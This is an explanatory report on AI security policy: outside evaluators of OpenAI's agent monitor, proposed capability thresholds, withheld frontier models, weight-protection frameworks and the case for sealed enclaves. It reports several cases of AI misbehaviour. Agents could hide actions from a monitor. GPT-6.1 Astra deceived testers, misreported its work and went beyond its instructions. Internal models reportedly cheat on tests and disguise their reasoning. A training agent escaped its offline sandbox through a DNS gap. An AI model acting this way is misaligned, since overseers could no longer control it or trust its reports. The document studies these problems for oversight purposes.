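Checking a company's claims about its model requires examining the model itself. In September, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman both promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. METR and Redwood Research had already each sent one researcher to a small trial, from 21 July to 11 August, to study the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes conditions close to those of an enclave. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who worked on company devices that never left the premises. The researchers still found several flaws, including one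 that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor.

Strict physical security evidently allows useful inspection, at least by two people over three weeks. The public learned much less than OpenAI, which received a 61-page report and could remove sensitive details from the broad summary given to everyone else. The researchers could not independently say what it had removed. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws in its working safeguards, but the researchers had not checked the fixes.

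On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. The table follows the account in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Time | Limits on what it can report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would catch them | Four months | OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
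| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of training by trial and error | Not given | Scope narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks | No public results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Not given | Main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's restriction would be the most damaging if applied to a developer with an enclave, because the public could learn nothing from the assessment about the one model it cannot otherwise examine. Apollo's terms are better because, if OpenAI withholds evidence, Apollo can say so and explain how this weakens its conclusions.

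Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may interview and must approve what Transluce sees. Mowshowitz agreed that this fell well short of Altman's promise. The assessors cannot read the company's internal messages, and none of them is assigned to check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. He still welcomed the agreements because nobody had forced OpenAI to sign them. The company's worry about leaks is also real. CNA notes that AI companies fear evaluators could take secrets to competitors, and some research insights are small enough for an evaluator to remember.

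Time may limit evaluators as much as access does. The three people who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the reading to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. An enclave full of agents would produce far more records, and evaluators could not take those records away to study, so they would need long stays and their own share of the chips inside.

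Anthropic has named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that the two companies have had a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they examine. METR is more independent because it relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although developers give it free use of their models (Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Anthropic was discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic were a separate project that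 began before Amodei's promise.

### Notice when a model crosses a threshold

Evaluators and quarterly reports may both arrive after staff have started relying on a model. An alternative is to require a company to give notice as soon as an internal model passes an agreed level of ability, before using it. Neither California's law nor New York's sets such a level. The federal testing scheme described earlier is voluntary and applies shortly before release, but a sealed model is never released.

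Pachocki goes further than notice and wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they won't cross until they can monitor and understand their models well enough to meet a stated milestone. His reason is that he expects methods for auditing a model's behaviour to become less reliable as models get better at recognising tests. AI-driven research could also produce a burst of advances in pretraining as early as 2027, and he doubts that safety work would keep up.

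A perplexity threshold would be convenient for a sealed site. The developer can measure the score as soon as pretraining ends, before building any agents, and only one number has to leave the site. If the agreed threshold were 0.70, the developer would report the crossing to the government, and an evaluator on site could repeat the measurement on a text the developer had never seen. Without that second measurement, a developer could lower its score by training on the test text, or raise it by testing an earlier version of the model. The threshold would also need a companion test for abilities added after pretraining. Otherwise, a developer could stay just above 0.70 and make its model much stronger through further training.

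Reports on internal use existed in some form by December 2026, as did outside evaluators, but agreed thresholds were still only a proposal. Microsoft answered OpenAI's post within days and committed to publishing its scores on a common test, but not to stopping at any particular score.

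## Have developers adopted it?

By December 2026 no leading developer had announced that it kept its strongest model in a sealed enclave, but several had temporarily withheld a strong model. A company could also adopt some parts of the scheme without the others, and five tests distinguish these parts.

1. Did the company withhold its strongest model?
2. Did it give theft as a reason?
3. Did it sell a smaller derivative instead?
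4. Did it reduce the number of copies and sites?
5. Did it claim protection against a leading state, or let an outsider check?

The table applies the tests to the best-known cases. GPT-6.1 Astra may not have been OpenAI's best model at the time, since the company had other unreleased models.

| Model | Strongest model withheld | Theft a stated reason | Weaker model sold instead | Fewer copies and sites | State-grade protection |
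|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos Preview | Yes, except from vetted partners | No: hacking by customers | Yes: the older Opus 4.6 | Unknown | No public claim |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Only its advanced hacking features | No: misuse | No: the same model, with refusals | Perhaps briefly, before release | No public claim |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Yes | No: deception and exceeding its instructions | Yes: GPT-6.1 Sol, later Terra | Unknown | No public claim |
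| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | For 13 days, except from vetted partners | No: misuse | Yes: older Gemini models | Unknown, but thousands of employees used it | No public claim |
| Meta's Muse | For several months | No: safety tests and unspecified security reviews | Unclear | Unknown | No public claim |
| Meta's Muse Wonder Full | Partly: on sale only inside Meta's coding product | No reason given | Yes: Muse Wonder, sold alongside it | Unknown | No public claim |

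### Restrictions on hacking ability

Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview in April because customers might use it for hacking. In Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, said that it could find "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities". Opus 4.6, then the company's best public model, had found about 500 in open-source software. The two counts are not strictly comparable, but a model that far ahead would also have been worth protecting from spies.

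Anthropic meant the restriction to be temporary, although Graham said it had never formally planned to offer this version to everyone. It intended to develop new safeguards on its weaker Opus models, where a failure would do less harm, and eventually let customers use Mythos-class models at scale. Graham expected other companies to have comparable models in six to 18 months. Anthropic put Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale after nine weeks.

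OpenAI withheld only the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, reported that the US government would be among the "alpha testers" who got them, and that the release was some weeks late because OpenAI had paused everything after the Hugging Face break-in. In August, OpenAI confined Astra to higher-security research environments, which may have reduced the number of places holding the weights, but only until the model went on sale.

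Google moved fastest. On 30 September it gave Gemini 4 Argon to vetted cybersecurity experts in its Fairwind programme, and BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks* reports that it set no date for wider release. It barred those partners from reselling or sharing their access, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. On 13 October it opened Argon to paying developers and subscribers around the world (Financial Express' *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon* (2026)). Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app* puts the model level with GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' general index. RTTNews' *Google Begins Gemini 4 Argon Rollout With Access Limited To Paying Users* (2026) reports that thousands of Google employees had used Argon in their work. Many people could therefore query the model, wherever Google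 kept its weights.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI announced that it had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The new model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It also carried on with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that was unsafe (Mint, *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*). But it was less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or giving up before finishing a hard task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said there was a trade-off, because a model that pushes harder through obstacles is also more likely to push through limits.

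This case comes closest to the commercial half of the scheme. OpenAI kept the stronger model in-house and sold GPT-6.1 Sol and then Terra, while the older GPT-6 Astra stayed available. But OpenAI held the model back because it misbehaved, and did not say how many copies it kept or who could run them. Jain said that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users, which implies a lower bar for models that only staff use. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI intended to investigate the problem and keep refining the underlying model.

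OpenAI had a replacement, GPT-6.2, on sale 50 days later, announcing it on 17 November, according to Mynavi News' *ChatGPTに「GPT-6.2」が登場* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra may be a repaired version of the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but outsiders cannot tell how the two differ because OpenAI compared the new model with GPT-6 Astra instead at the launch.

GPT-6.2 Astra can also help with AI self-improvement, the ability Aschenbrenner most wanted to keep from China. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that it is OpenAI's first public model to reach the High level for AI self-improvement, and that it also reaches Critical for hacking. GeekWeek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* explains that a model at this level can speed up research on the next generation, for example by proposing changes to code or training, though people still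 have to supervise it.

OpenAI responded with more monitoring and stricter filters on dangerous requests. It sold the model to ChatGPT subscribers and through its API, for 20 per cent less than GPT-6 Astra. Microsoft also offered it through its Foundry platform and Copilot products. Six days after the announcement, OpenAI gave the same High rating to the everyday chat version of GPT-6.2, which it had built from the cheaper Sol. If OpenAI had sealed Astra and sold only Sol, it would still have sold a model it rated High for AI self-improvement.

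### Meta

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September that the company had postponed Muse by several months for safety testing and security reviews (ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026)). He did not say whether the reviews concerned model theft. Muse is also the name of Meta's personal assistant, so the company may have delayed the assistant rather than its strongest model. Meta also did not release its large teacher model, Behemoth, the year before, for reasons that remain unclear.

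In October Meta released what it called its most capable models to date. Any developer can buy access to Muse Wonder through Meta's API, but the stronger Muse Wonder Full is available only to subscribers to Meta's coding product, Muse Code. Muse Wonder scores 52 on Artificial Analysis' index and Muse Wonder Full scores 56, according to Free Press Journal's *Meta Launches Muse Wonder & Muse Wonder Full Advanced AI Models*. Keeping the stronger model out of the API could make it harder to distil and could bring customers to Meta's own tools. It does little to protect the model from spies, because Meta still has to run it for paying subscribers.

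Meta used to give away the weights of its Llama models but made its Muse models proprietary, one step that any enclave would require. Hindustan Times expected Muse to replace Llama (*Meta unveils Muse media generation models, and signals shift to proprietary AI*).

Zuckerberg's position on who should use the strongest models is nearly the opposite of the enclave approach. He said that Meta uses most of its computing power to serve users rather than to advance its own internal systems, which he considers the safer way to develop AI. Forlini (2026) reported in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* that he also rejects a coordinated slowdown.

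### Why the restrictions ended

Companies withheld these models because they feared what customers would do with them or what the models would do on their own. A company can resolve either concern within weeks, by improving its misuse filters or retraining the model. Neither fix protects against theft, which would require keeping the model sealed until rivals catch up, and none of these companies announced that it would do so.

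Restrictions on particular features have lasted longer. After Argon went on general sale, vetted defenders still got a version with special cybersecurity abilities, and Google widened the programme to hundreds of new partners, according to The News International's *Google’s flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here*. OpenAI also continued to reserve its strongest hacking tools for approved customers. These arrangements restrict who can use the models, not how many copies exist. Forlini reported in September that OpenAI sees sales to cyber defenders as a critical source of revenue.

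Developers may worry about theft more than their announcements suggest. A company has to explain what it will do if the public finds out that its model misbehaved or helped a criminal, but it may not even know when a spy has stolen a model. It also has little to gain from telling customers that it expects a theft.

### What the safety frameworks promise about weights

Each of the four companies has published a framework that links protections to a model's dangerous abilities, but none promises to keep its strongest model in a few copies at one site.

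**Anthropic's** framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which for years defined protections by "AI Safety Level", or ASL. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) repeated the company's commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety and security measures kept the risk acceptable. It also narrowed the range of attackers that ASL-3 security must protect against. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but from May 2025 it excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. A foreign intelligence service would recruit such people, so ASL-3 security as Anthropic defines it falls well short of the protection an enclave is meant to provide.

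The controls themselves overlap more with the SL5 draft. In 2024 Anthropic (2026) described plans to give staff only temporary access to weights, with approval from more than one person, and to provide research tools that do not need direct access to the weights. It also planned to plant fake weights to catch intruders and to sweep its offices for listening devices. Anthropic called these descriptions non-binding, and they do not limit the number of copies of the weights. In May 2025, when it first applied ASL-3 to a model, it announced preliminary limits on outgoing bandwidth from systems holding its weights. It gave no figure, so outsiders cannot work out how long a theft would take.

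Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy in February 2026 around published risk reports and a safety roadmap. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, moves the notes on ASLs to an appendix. The rewrite also created the most formal provision for outside checks. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, has been able to request an external review of the risk reports and approve the reviewers. Reviewing a report is a much less direct test of security than having professional hackers try to steal the weights.

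**Google DeepMind.** The 2025 version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework based its recommendations on RAND's scale. The highest level it recommended was SL4, for a model that could automate AI research. An enclave is meant to reach SL5. For Argon, Google said it had assessed malicious use, prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material the model reads) and misalignment under the framework.

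**OpenAI** uses its own levels rather than RAND's. Its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before a model rated High is released, and also during development for one rated Critical, which fits its handling of Astra in August. None of the four outside assessments OpenAI arranged in November tests whether a spy could steal the weights.

Meta said in *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) that it trains, evaluates and releases its strongest models according to its Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. The announcement covers privacy, harmful requests and help for defenders, but doesn't specify a level of protection for the weights.

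### The November debate

By late 2026, some people at Anthropic and OpenAI, along with some outside researchers, were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others were debating whether to train new ones at all (Mills, 2026). *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published on 24 November, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the discussions. They told Axios that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale and had struggled to make them safe enough to release.

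The reported reasons concern control. Training by trial and error rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models are better at cheating on them, including by getting around safety measures. Developers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but according to the sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading version for observers. Employees also feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

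OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", because the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security. That delay is the clearest case of a company giving something up for security, although Anthropic did not say whether the added security was meant to prevent theft, contain the model, or both.

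Anthropic's point is a serious objection to simply not releasing a model. OpenAI's unreleased models took part in the Hugging Face attack, and the company later deactivated one of them. An internal model with broad access to a company's systems can do harm even if no customer ever uses it. The objection is weaker against an enclave, which would restrict what the model can reach as well as who can use it. But an enclave does not make the model honest with the staff who rely on its work.

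Mills's account is good evidence that the debate was happening because it draws on many sources. However, the sources were anonymous, and Axios did not report how many senior people favoured internal use only. Neither company announced such a policy. OpenAI had put GPT-6.2 Astra on sale a week before the article appeared, and Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 the same month.

One option under discussion, as summarised by Business Today, is for companies to keep the strongest models and sell access through products for business, science and mathematics, instead of offering the full abilities to everyone. This resembles the enclave's way of sending out finished results. The added security would depend on the product. A service that returned a few checked proofs a day could run from a sealed site, but one that answered millions of business users would need copies of the model in many data centres,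 as a chatbot does.

### Could an enclave exist without outsiders knowing?

No public evidence shows that any of these companies operates a sealed enclave. The models they sell cannot be in one, because those models serve millions of customers. Outsiders have to rely on indirect signs to judge whether unreleased models are kept in one.

One sign is that an OpenAI training system meant to be offline still had a route to the internet. On 20 September, an agent OpenAI was training on it found a gap in DNS, the system that looks up the network addresses of websites, and used it to reach a public chatbot. Mint reports that a monitor alerted the company after 15 minutes and that the run stopped about two and a half hours later.

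Nobody has suggested that the agent tried to copy any weights, and a DNS gap carries little data. The slow response would matter more on a faster connection. In two and a half hours, a ten-gigabit line could carry about 11 terabytes, compared with about 1 gigabyte for the one-megabit line imagined earlier.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI told reporters that it was making its testing environments more isolated so that models could not escape. After the September incident, it stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most powerful models until it had added further precautions. It took these measures to contain its own models, but isolating a network to keep a model in also makes it harder for a remote thief to break in. If developers build something like an enclave, their first reason may be to contain their models.

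A developer could also already have such an enclave and not disclose it, since a description of the defences would help an attacker plan. Outsiders normally cannot see how many copies of a model exist, which buildings hold them, how many people can reach them or how much bandwidth the outgoing connection has. They would probably not hear about attempted thefts, or even a successful one. A company's protection could therefore be much better or much worse than its published framework suggests.

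Outsiders sometimes see what a hidden model can do. In November, according to Axios, a mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, with the help of a Claude research model that the company had not released. The public cannot learn from such a result how well the company guards the model.
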